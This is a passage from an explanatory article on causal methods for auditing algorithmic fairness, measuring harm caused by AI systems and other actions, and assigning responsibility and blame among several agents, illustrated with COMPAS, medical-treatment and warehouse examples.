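On 50,000 simulated records, the resulting intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The researchers then applied the algorithm to COMPAS scores, using one graph for each protected attribute. They counted scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The table gives the intervals in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the three effects add up to the observed gap.

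| Comparison | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed gap in high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants and all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Rho and colleagues give a range of −23.5 to 0.1 for the direct effect of becoming older, and −5.8 to 17.4 for the indirect effect of sex. The range for age includes zero, so age might have no direct effect.

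The narrow interval for race, which looks like the strongest finding, depends entirely on the graph, in which race affects neither the score nor anything that affects the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and COMPAS automatically passes the counterfactual fairness test. The spurious effect has to equal the observed gap, so its interval mostly reflects the limited number of records. Rho and colleagues describe this effect as the increase in a person's chance of a high score had that person been African-American. But under their graph, changing a person's race would not change the score, so the 25 points are a difference between groups of people.

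They argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair, since software could use a hidden factor such as a postcode to disadvantage African-American defendants. That moral position is reasonable, but it is separate from the claim that the same defendant would have received a different score.

According to the algorithm, being a man would have raised some women's chance of a high score and lowered others'. A woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score if she had been a man. A woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences would have been 2 to 41 percentage points less likely to get one. An average over all women could hide both effects.

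The intervals also depend on how the algorithm draws its models. Rho and colleagues explain that 95% of the models that fit the data give a value inside the interval, but this share depends on the probabilities they assign to models before seeing any data. In Maria's case, the agency's data allow any value from 0 to 100% for q, the chance that she would have kept up with her rent without the flag. An analyst who starts with a bell curve for q centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, will report an interval of about 40% to 60%. More data will never change it, because every value of q fits the data equally well. An auditor who wants the worst case needs the extremes, which Rho and colleagues suggest approximating by the lowest and highest values drawn.

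### Repeating the audit over many discovered graphs

Valério and colleagues measure how much a verdict depends on uncertainty about the arrows. Their audit needs a dataset, a trained classifier and any restrictions on the arrows that the auditor wants to impose:

1. Draw many random samples from the training data, with repetition, and run a program that searches for causal graphs on each one.
2. List every graph that fits each sample equally well. If the program can't tell whether X causes Z or Z causes X, the list includes both.
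3. Fit a causal model to each graph, and use it to generate the record that each test person would have had in another group.
4. Run the classifier on these imagined records and see how much its results vary between graphs.

Graph entropy measures how much the graphs disagree. For an arrow that appears in a share p of them, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An arrow that appears in every graph has an entropy of 0, one that appears in 90% has 0.47, and one that appears in half has 1. The researchers average the entropy over all arrows that appear in at least one graph. They summarise the fairness results with two switch rates. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if they belonged to the other group, and the negative switch rate is the share with a positive prediction who would get a negative one.

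The first test of the audit used 1,000 simulated people, each with a group and two other characteristics, X₁ and X₂. These results are for a logistic regression classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the characteristics.

| Restriction on the arrows | Graph entropy | Variance of a person's score between graphs | Positive switch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.0126 | 20.5% (0 to 60%) |
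| Nothing causes group | 0.37 | 0.0006 | 57.9% (50 to 66.7%) |
| A stricter causal order | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 57.6% (50 to 62.6%) |
| Group doesn't affect X₁ | 0.54 | 0.0001 | 0.4% (0 to 6.7%) |
| Group doesn't affect X₂ | 0.83 | 0.0115 | 18.4% (0 to 59.2%) |

Without restrictions, the audit can't rule out either perfect fairness or severe discrimination. If the auditor specifies that nothing causes a person's group, the variance of the scores falls from 0.0126 to 0.0006 and the audit clearly finds discrimination. But if the auditor instead forbids the arrow from group to X₁, the audit finds almost no discrimination, and the variance is the lowest in the table.

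Graph entropy is only a partial warning. It is higher with the forbidden arrow than with either causal order. But the arrows among group and the things it affects matter most for the verdict, and for those arrows alone, the entropy with the forbidden arrow is 0.26, lower than the 0.37 when the only restriction is that nothing causes group.

The researchers next trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records of black and white defendants, without using race. They specified that race, age and sex come before everything else and don't affect one another, which left 352 graphs. Changing white defendants' race to black switched between 27% and 42% of the predictions that they would not reoffend, depending on the classifier. No interval was more than five percentage points wide, and one ran from 28.8% to 28.8%.

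Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers that predict income from the Adult census data. Without restrictions, the results suggested no discrimination by sex but were very uncertain. With a causal order that put sex, race, age and native country first, the audit found discrimination against women with high confidence, even though graph entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. They suggest that a rise in entropy means the data don't support a new restriction, but a person's age clearly comes before her present job, regardless of the entropy. They also offer a better explanation for the rise in this case: the unrestricted search had assigned high confidence to unrealistic arrows.

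### When agreement is weak evidence

All 352 COMPAS graphs put race before a defendant's criminal record, and none allows a hidden common cause. Under those two assumptions, any correlation between race and criminal record must be an effect of race, so the graphs all imply that changing someone's race would change the record. Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes and use a graph in which race has no effect on the record. The two audits examine different software, but they start from the same public records and give opposite answers about whether a defendant's record would have been different if the defendant's race had been.

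An auditor can't determine whether hidden common causes produced the correlation by checking more graphs that assume there are none. If the chance that they did is 30%, it will still be 30% after the auditor has checked a thousand such graphs.

Valério and colleagues also leave the choice of coupling out of their intervals. They vary the graph but use deterministic counterfactuals, so each model gives each person exactly one alternative record. In the COMPAS and Adult audits, the models are linear and each person keeps the same personal terms when moved to the other group. But a single graph is compatible with many couplings, which can give very different switch rates.

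For example, suppose software flags anyone whose risk score is above 1. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the average is 0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Two models with the same arrows and the same data can give different results for moving the first group's members to the second. If everyone keeps the same rank, the software would flag 18% of the people it had cleared and clear nobody it had flagged. If the correlation between a person's scores in the two groups is only 0.5, it would flag 25% of the people it had cleared and clear 39% of those it had flagged.

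An auditor can also get a precise estimate from a doubtful graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares two graphs for the same heart failure data, an established benchmark and a graph from the FCI search that disagrees with it. Under the FCI graph, the direct effect of the protected attribute for individual variables changed sign and became about ten times smaller. The estimates of the overall direct and indirect effects were also more precise, with standard deviations below 10%, compared with more than 39% under the benchmark graph.

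Agreement across models is better evidence when someone has looked hard for a model that gives a different verdict. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) describes such a search, which tests common fairness advice such as training on all available features. The search starts with causal graphs learned from data, including several that fit equally well, and keeps altering the most promising ones until the advice fails or time runs out. A failure shows that the advice isn't reliable in general, but a search that finds no failure may have missed a model in which the advice fails.

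Other methods require less knowledge of the causal graph. Valério and colleagues describe one by Zuo and colleagues (2022) that trains a predictor only on features the protected attribute can't affect. It can identify such features even when some arrows remain undecided. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) groups variables into clusters and aims for a weaker kind of fairness, in which setting everyone's race or sex to one value or another produces the same distribution of predictions. This criterion concerns an intervention, so it doesn't need a coupling. The method had the best average accuracy and fairness of the practical alternatives tested on three standard datasets. But the true causal models for those datasets are unknown, so the researchers measured fairness using graphs from earlier work.

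Sometimes an auditor can prove a verdict for a whole family of models. Bhadane and colleagues show that in every model of Berkeley admissions without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies that men and women have the same overall admission rate. Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate overall, so, leaving aside chance variation, no model in that family passes the test, whatever its coupling. The test also counts the effect of sex on which department people chose, so failing it doesn't show that the admissions committees discriminated. The proof assumes that applicants' sex has no hidden link to their other characteristics, which could be false if different kinds of men and women decided to apply.

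## When an AI system counts as having caused harm

A claim that an AI system harmed someone depends on a coupling, as a fairness verdict does, but also on a baseline. A patient can be worse off with the software's decision than with a doctor's but better off than with no decision at all, so people who choose different baselines will disagree about whether the software harmed her.

### Harm compared with a default action

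The most widely accepted philosophical definition says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a measure. The analyst first picks a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical policy. If the system took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

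The sum runs over every outcome y* that the person might have had under the default action. P(y* | a, y) is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Outcomes worse than the actual one count towards benefit instead of harm. If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the harm to a patient who died is the probability that she would have survived under the default.

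Richens and colleagues apply this to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so software that looks only at that rate would rate them equally, but doctors prefer treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

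The 10% figure assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not. By this measure, the treatment would harm nobody if it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, and 20% of patients if it killed only those who were going to recover.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in average outcome between that action and the default action. Software that maximises the average outcome therefore gives harm and benefit equal weight, however large the harm. To make the software more cautious, they subtract λh from the outcome, where h is the harm and λ is a number they call harm aversion. If λ is 2, the software will choose a harmful action over the default only if the expected benefit is more than three times the expected harm.

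### Harm compared with a default outcome

Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with no bombing finds no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use this case to argue for a different definition. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

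1. The person ends up worse off than a default level of well-being.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has Halpern's technical sense, which lets the analyst keep some facts as they actually were while changing the action. If the analyst keeps the fact that the rebels killed no one, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them if the default is survival. Richens and colleagues have a more elaborate measure for such cases that counts only some causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that it includes no principled way to choose the paths.

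The verdict also depends on which alternatives the analyst lists. In another of their examples, a driverless car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so instead of alerting him, it steers into the safety fence, injuring him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely.

If the default is the action "do nothing", the car did not harm the driver. If the default is the outcome "no injury", it did, because without the swerve he would have been unhurt, holding fixed that the car never hit the stationary one. Beckers and colleagues do not call this "strict" harm, since the real alternative to swerving was worse, and the manufacturer could argue that the harm was justified. But the driver says he would have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the analyst adds "alert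 the driver" to the car's options, and the driver is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him.

The two accounts also give different amounts of harm for the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the default outcome is recovery and the analyst compares each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed later. These figures assume that the effects of the treatments and of the disease are independent. By the same reasoning, leaving patients untreated would harm 46% of them.

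| | Patients who recover | Harmed, if the default action is no treatment | Harmed, if the default outcome is recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default mainly because a doctor who refused to treat all patients would then count as harming none of them (bottom row).

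### From no system to ordinary human care

Whether an AI system counts as having caused harm can depend on the baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of software that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies without surgery. The software harmed the patient if the baseline is ordinary human care and a radiologist would have found the tumour. If the baseline is instead no system, and nobody would have read the scan, the software did no harm because the patient would have died anyway.

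The hospital might reply that using the software is the best policy, so the family should compare the death only with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default and give no general method for settling it.

An invented example shows what each side could establish. Suppose 1,000 patients have operable tumours, and each patient will live if the tumour is found and die if it is not. The software finds 950 of the tumours, and radiologists would find 900.

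| Baseline | Patients the software saves | Patients it harms | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the scans | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Radiologists read the scans | 50 to 100 | 0 to 50 | 50 |

The software saves 50 more lives than radiologists would. But the radiologists' overall success rate of 90% doesn't determine the chance that a radiologist would have found a tumour the software missed. That chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the software may miss tumours that everyone finds difficult or tumours that are obvious to people. The hospital could investigate this by having radiologists read the same scan later, mixed in with others so that they don't know which patient died.

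Baselines can also shift over time. If the hospital makes the software its standard practice and an analyst then treats standard practice as the default action, the software no longer counts as harming anyone, however many tumours it misses, because its action is the default. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this objection with a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. They say the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though the prescription was the default.

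### The probability of necessity

People who agree on a baseline can still disagree about whether a particular injury would have happened under it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both in fact occurred:

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Here X is 1 if the system acted, Y is 1 if there was an injury, and Y₀ is the value Y would have had without the system.

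Suppose a company randomly assigns its warehouse workers to schedules made by an AI system or by a manager. Over a year, 30% of those under the system and 20% of those under the manager suffer an injury. Sam worked under the system and hurt his back. Random assignment rules out confounding, so the two rates show what would happen to the whole workforce under each arrangement. Let a be the share of workers who would suffer an injury only under the system, b the share who would do so only under the manager, and c the share who would do so either way. Then

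a + c = 0.30 and b + c = 0.20

so a = 0.10 + b. Since Sam suffered an injury under the system,

PN = a / (a + c) = (0.10 + b) / 0.30

The share b can't be below 0 or above 0.20, so PN is between 1/3 and 1. If p₁ is the injury rate with the system and p₀ the rate without it, the general bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions.

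The trial does not determine b, the share of workers whom the system protects. The system might protect some workers by giving them lighter work while it overloads others. If it never prevents an injury, b is 0 and PN is 1/3. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, or "no prevention". Under this assumption, PN equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p₁/p₀ (1.5 here). Epidemiologists often use this formula to attribute cases of a disease to an exposure, but rarely state the assumption it requires.

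In a complete chancy model, by contrast, Sam's outcome under the manager would be a new random draw, so PN is the share of workers under the manager who avoid injury, 80%.

Many civil claims depend on whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided. In Sam's case, PN exceeds one half if b exceeds 0.05, so his claim fails if the system protects fewer than 5 workers in 100 and succeeds if it protects more. Because the totals are fixed, the system must cause another injury for each one it prevents. Evidence that it protects many workers would therefore help Sam's claim against the company.

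Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2. Without confounding, meeting that threshold guarantees that PN is above one half under any coupling. But a relative risk of 1.5 doesn't show that Sam is wrong, since his PN could still be as high as 1.

### Weaker assumptions about who is at risk

"No prevention" and a complete model are both very strong assumptions. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study the assumptions that lie between them. They first prove that, without further restrictions, chancy models allow exactly the same values of PN as deterministic ones. The 80% figure comes from assuming that the model leaves out no cause.

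If there are hidden causes, such as an old back problem, workers differ in their chance of injury under each arrangement. One of the limits Watson and Beckers consider on how these chances can vary is stochastic monotonicity, the assumption that the action never lowers anyone's chance of the outcome. This is weaker than "no prevention", because a worker whose chance of injury is 25% under either arrangement satisfies it but might still have been injured under the manager and not under the system.

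The margin condition requires that, whatever the hidden circumstances, the chance of each outcome stays at least some positive distance ε from both 0 and 1. No deterministic model can satisfy this, because its hidden circumstances always determine the outcome.

The next table applies the formulas of Tian and Pearl and of Watson and Beckers to Sam's case.

| Assumption, in addition to random assignment | PN | Would Sam more likely than not have avoided injury? |
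|---|---|---|
| None | 33% to 100% | Undecided |
| The system never prevents an injury | 33% | No |
| The system never lowers anyone's chance of injury | 33% to 85% | Undecided |
| Everyone's chance of injury is between 6% and 94% under either arrangement | Just over 50% to 91% | Yes |
| The model leaves out no cause | 80% | Yes |

The trial results fit every row, so they can't show whether the true margin is 0, 6 or 20 percentage points. They would rule out a margin above 20, because the average chance of injury under the manager is 20%. Someone who thinks that a few very careful workers have almost no risk would reject the margin of 6, and with it the "yes" in that row.

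A third assumption, soft exogeneity, is that hidden circumstances shift a person's chance of receiving the treatment by at most δ. It is meant for data with some confounding, so it adds nothing to Sam's case, where assignment was random.

Watson and Beckers tested two of these assumptions on models they had fitted to real data, so they knew the true answers. One model used a trial of a job-search programme for unemployed workers in Michigan, with depression at the start of the trial as the hidden cause. Setting δ to its true value of 0.0125 narrowed the range for PN by about 40%. The other model used census data on education and income, with age as the hidden cause. Assuming the true margin of 0.122 reduced the width of the range from 0.344 to 0.069.

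For each assumption, the paper derives a condition that the data must satisfy. The job-search data rule out any δ below about 0.006, and the census data rule out margins above about 0.159. But meeting the condition means only that some model with that δ or margin fits the data. In the census example, a margin of 0.15 meets the condition even though the true margin is smaller, so an analyst who assumed it might report a range that excludes the right answer. Watson and Beckers recommend either using background knowledge to choose cautious values or reporting the range for many values, as in a sensitivity analysis.

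### What people's own choices reveal

The test for stochastic monotonicity compares a trial with records of people who chose for themselves. The overall rate of the outcome among those people must lie between the two rates in the trial. Tian and Pearl use the same test for "no prevention".

Suppose that before the trial, the warehouse workers could choose whether the system or the manager made their schedules, and only 12% were injured in a year. That is below both trial rates, so some workers must have been safer under the system and others under the manager, and many must have chosen well. If everyone had worked under the system, 30% would have been injured, so at least 18% avoided injury by choosing the manager. Therefore a is at least 0.18, and PN is at least 0.18/0.30, or 60%. Sam's claim would succeed without any assumption about the coupling, provided that the workers and the work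 were the same in both periods.

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) use this kind of reasoning to argue that doctors should consider each patient's probabilities of benefit and harm as well as a drug's average effect. In their example, a trial of a drug for a deadly disease gives the same results for men and women: 49% recover with the drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, the recovery rate is 70% both for those who take the drug and for those who avoid it. Among women, it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who avoid it.

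Of every 100 men, 70 would choose the drug, and 49 of those 70 recover with it. According to the trial, 49 of the 100 would recover if they all took the drug, so none of the 30 who would avoid it would recover on it. But 21 of those 30 recover without it, so the drug would kill those 21. The trial also found that only 21 of the 100 would recover if nobody took the drug. Those 21 are all men who would avoid it, so none of the 70 would recover without it, and it saves the 49 who recover with it.

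The same reasoning shows that, of 100 women, all 30 who avoid the drug would recover if they took it, and none of the 70 who choose it would recover without it. The drug saves 28 women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women can take it without hesitation, while men face a 21% risk of dying because of it, a risk that the trial alone could not reveal.

### The dispute over personalised treatment

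Dawid and Senn object first to how doctors would use these probabilities. Suppose a doctor treats a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, the probability of benefit is 49% and the probability of harm is 21%, so the doctor withholds the drug and 21% of men recover. If the doctor followed the average effect and treated all of them, 49% would recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how the first policy could be ethical.

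They add that a doctor who knows whether a man would choose the drug doesn't need the probability of harm. If the doctor gives the drug only to the men who want it, the recovery rate is 70%. Exact answers like those in this example also require extreme facts, such as a group of men who never recover on the drug. Dawid and Senn call a similar degree of certainty in a trial "a most unusual state of affairs".

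Their other objection is that the method needs trial patients and ordinary patients to be alike, even in which treatment they would choose, and they rarely are. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed at the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients who took the same drug. The calculation about Sam has the same serious practical problem, since a warehouse may change its staff or its work from year to year.

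Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than the same patient would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient gets a treatment that has worse expected results for people with the same known characteristics. A doctor can cause counterfactual harm while following an accepted standard of care, and Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that this would violate the rule in medical ethics to do no harm.

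According to Sarvet and Stensrud, the weighting in Mueller and Pearl's approach treats killing a patient with a drug as worse than letting one die by withholding it. Some people will accept that, but Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a policy based on it will generally lead to more deaths. No one can check afterwards which patients the policy spared from harm.

Mueller and Pearl replied that a purely interventionist analysis would miss the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that an interventionist analysis of the same data would detect it. Among men who would avoid the drug, taking it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points. This is an ordinary average effect in a group that doctors could identify by asking patients whether they would take the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that the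 combined data establish that some counterfactual harm occurs if and only if the data also establish interventionist harm among either those who would choose the treatment or those who would avoid it.

This result is about detecting harm, so it doesn't settle how much harm there is. In the case of Maria, the benefits claimant, neither analysis of the agency's trial would detect any harm from flags, even though flags might cause half of all claimants to fall behind on their rent. The two sides can also agree that the drug kills some men and still disagree about what to do when a doctor doesn't know which men would avoid it. That disagreement is about values, and *Quantifying Harm* adds that Mueller and Pearl's side treats withholding treatment as the default action, which brings all the problems of that baseline.

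### Deciding without knowing the probability of harm

Trials usually leave the probability of harm uncertain, which Dawid and Senn, like Sarvet and Stensrud, consider a reason against using that probability. Sarvet and Stensrud note that common ways of handling the uncertainty, such as minimising the worst possible regret or assigning probabilities to its possible values, can lead to different treatment choices.

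A doctor doesn't always need the exact figure, though. Let B be the probability of benefit, H the probability of harm, and E the average effect. Since B = H + E, a rule that requires B to be more than (1 + λ) times H comes down to

H < E/λ

With E = 0.28 and λ = 2, the doctor should treat if H is below 0.14. If the highest possible value of H is below that threshold, the decision is the same for every possible value of H. If λ is 0, a death from the drug counts the same as a death from withholding it, so H doesn't matter and the doctor should treat whenever the average effect is positive.

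Watson and Beckers illustrate this by pairing the same trial results with different records of patients' choices. Of 100 patients, 70 choose the drug and 28 of them recover, while 30 avoid it and 14 of them recover.

Based on the trial alone, the drug can harm at most 21 patients, because only 21 would recover without it. The records of choices lower this limit. Of those 21 patients, 14 avoid the drug and 7 choose it, so it can harm at most 7 of the people who choose it. If everyone took the drug, 49 would recover, including 28 who choose it and 21 of the 30 who avoid it. The other 9 who avoid it would not recover on it, so the drug can harm at most 9 of the people who avoid it and at most 16 patients in total.

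Stochastic monotonicity lowers the limit again, to 11.5. In the worst case it allows, some patients recover only with the drug, and the rest have the same chance of recovery with or without it, so harm comes only from bad luck.

| Data and assumptions | Highest possible H | Decision if λ = 2 | Highest λ at which the rule supports treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.21 | Undecided | 1.33 |
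| Trial and records of choices | 0.16 | Undecided | 1.75 |
| The same data, and the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0.115 | Treat | 2.44 |
| The same data, and the drug never prevents a recovery | 0 | Treat | No limit |

In the third row, the decision is the same for any H from 0 to 0.115, but this range depends on assuming stochastic monotonicity. The data pass the test for that assumption, because 42% of patients recover when they choose for themselves, which is between 21% and 49%. However, the test shows only that the drug helps on average, both among patients who would choose it and among those who would avoid it. If the drug lowers the chance of recovery for some unrecognised group within either, H could be as high as 0.16, and the decision under the rule might then be not to treat.

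Sometimes the data are enough to decide on treatment without an extra assumption. Dawid and Senn gave an example in which H lies between 0 and 0.12 and complained that its exact value remains unknown. Watson and Beckers point out that even 0.12 is below 0.14, so the rule supports treatment.

Harm also means something slightly different in a chancy model. If every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a useless pill, H is 25%, since a quarter of the time a patient would do badly with the pill and well without it. In a deterministic model, a pill that does nothing has an H of 0. Watson and Beckers therefore warn that a λ chosen for deterministic models is stricter than intended when applied to a chancy one.

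Bounds can also settle a complaint after the event. In the example with 100 patients, 42 choose the drug and die. At most 7 of them would have recovered without it, so the probability that any one of them would have recovered is at most 1 in 6, whatever the coupling. A family that had to show that the patient would more likely than not have recovered without the drug would lose. But if the patient would have avoided the drug and received it only because of the trial, the same probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

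## How responsibility is divided among several agents

The tests for harm compare one action with an alternative. Often several agents, such as two AI systems or an AI system and the doctor who supervises it, contribute to an injury, and people want to know how responsible each one was. The usual legal test is whether the injury would have happened without the agent's action, but when there are several agents, none of them may count as responsible under this test.

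Halpern's *Actual Causality* describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, which burns down. If either match alone would have been enough, the forest would still have burned without the other, so neither match passes the "but for" test, although nothing else started the fire. If it took both matches to burn the forest down, each of them passes.

The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose a company uses one agent to update prices and another to compile sales reports. At noon, both start large jobs on the same database, which crashes and takes the company's website offline. Either job alone might have crashed it, or it might have taken both. If neither agent had run a job of that size before, the logs would fit both explanations. Engineers could test them by running each job alone on a copy of the database, but until they do, they won't know whether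 the "but for" test clears both agents or neither.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation repairs the test by letting the analyst apply it in adjusted circumstances. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, an event or combination of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. If the analyst holds some suitably chosen other facts as they actually were, changing the events would have changed the outcome.
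3. No smaller part of the combination meets the first two conditions.

When either match is enough to burn the forest, changing only one can't save it, whatever else the analyst holds fixed. Changing both would save it, so the two matches together are the cause, and each is part of that cause. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this technical sense. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions, such as an arsonist's sneeze.

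Holding facts fixed changes the verdict when one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the "but for" test. In fact, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No fact the analyst could hold fixed would make Billy's throw a cause.

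Finding every cause in this way can take a lot of computation. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to list all the actual causes of an outcome and nothing else, and shows that it is practical for models with up to 15 variables. The method takes the causal model as given, so it could list the causes of the database crash under either model but would not show which model is right.

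### Degrees of responsibility

An event either is an actual cause or isn't, but people usually think that responsibility comes in degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on what the agent did. An agent that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

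Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G in an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted for Mr. G, Mr. B would have won by only 6–5, and each of his remaining voters would have been decisive. The number of votes that must change before a given voter becomes decisive, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six voters for Mr. B has a degree of 1. If it was 1001–0, k is 500 and each voter has a degree of 1/501.

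This calculation uses an older version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which lets the analyst change other facts as well as hold them fixed. In the 2015 version, the degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of variables that the analyst has to change or hold fixed, including the agent's own. Six votes have to change in the 11–0 election, so the degree is again 1/6.

Applied to the forest fire and the database crash, the formula gives these results.

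| | Other changes before one agent is decisive | Each agent's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Either match or job is enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| It takes both | 0 | 1 |

The agents did the same things in both rows, yet their responsibility doubles. The direction of the change may also seem odd, because a job that could crash the database by itself is more dangerous than one that needs help. Chockler and Halpern accept that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They also point out that each winning voter has a degree of 1 after both a 1–0 vote and a 100–99 vote, although the 100 winning voters may each feel that they share responsibility.

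If ten agents each start a job that would have crashed the database on its own, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10. A company could therefore make each agent look less responsible by adding more agents. American law often prevents this. According to Chockler and Halpern, it is a standard principle that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Engineers, however, want a low degree of responsibility when the outcome is that a system works, because it means the system could survive the loss of several components.

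### Blame and whose beliefs should count

The degree of responsibility assumes that the analyst knows the model and all the facts, but agents usually have to act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as expected responsibility:

blame = Σ P(M, u) × (degree of responsibility in M, u)

The sum covers every pair of a causal model M and a background state u that the agent considered possible before acting, and P is the probability the agent assigned to that pair.

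Suppose the pricing agent was sure that the reporting agent would also run its job, but thought it equally likely that one job or two would crash the database. Its degree of blame is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4

If it gave the other job only a probability p of running, its blame is 1/2 + p/4. If p is 0, it would have expected to crash the database by itself under one model and to do no damage under the other, so its blame is 1/2.

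Agents can be equally to blame for an outcome even when only one of them is responsible for it. In another of their examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks that all the rifles are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

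If blame is based on an agent's actual beliefs, an agent that knows very little will get very little blame, which is a reason not to rely on those beliefs. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, and a patient dies from it. Given what the doctor believed, his blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he should have had, his blame would be high. The analyst could also use the beliefs the doctor had after the death. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

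For the pricing agent, the choice could change its blame from 0 to 1. Suppose nothing it had read suggested that a job could crash the database, so its blame is 0 when judged by its own beliefs. Suppose also that the database manual warns against running two large jobs at once, and that a shared calendar showed the other job starting at noon. An agent that had consulted both would have expected the crash, so the pricing agent's blame is 1 when judged by those beliefs. It may also be hard to establish what an AI agent believed, whereas people can at least debate what it should have checked.

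When blame is judged by beliefs held after the event, it again depends on the probability of necessity. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so the spraying costs Glenn $30 on average. But once Glenn has caught a cold, they put Joe's blame at 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. As in the case of Sam, the warehouse worker, this figure assumes that the spraying never prevents a cold. They say that other models of the story would also be reasonable.

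### Choosing the variables

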